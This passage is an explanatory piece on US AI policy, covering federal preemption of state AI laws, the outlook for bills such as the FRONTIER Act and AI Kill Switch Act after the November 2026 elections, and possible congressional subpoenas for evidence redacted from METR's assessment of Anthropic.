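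LawAI suggests that a federal override of state laws should extend only as far as the federal rules that replace them. In 2025 the House passed a broader override, which would have banned enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years without setting federal safety rules in their place. Supporters cut the ban to five years and added exceptions, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### After the November elections

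Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills not enacted by then expire, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will have to reintroduce them. Both bills had bipartisan support, which should help. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate committee that would handle much of this legislation.

The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Trump has preferred voluntary agreements and a single, light national policy, so he may ask for a bill to preempt state laws in exchange for signing it. Democrats who want to keep SB 53 would then have to decide how many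 federal duties would justify giving it up.

The new majorities can demand information without his agreement. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Congress could start with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for it. A committee could read the evidence in private and would not have to show that any consumer had been deceived.
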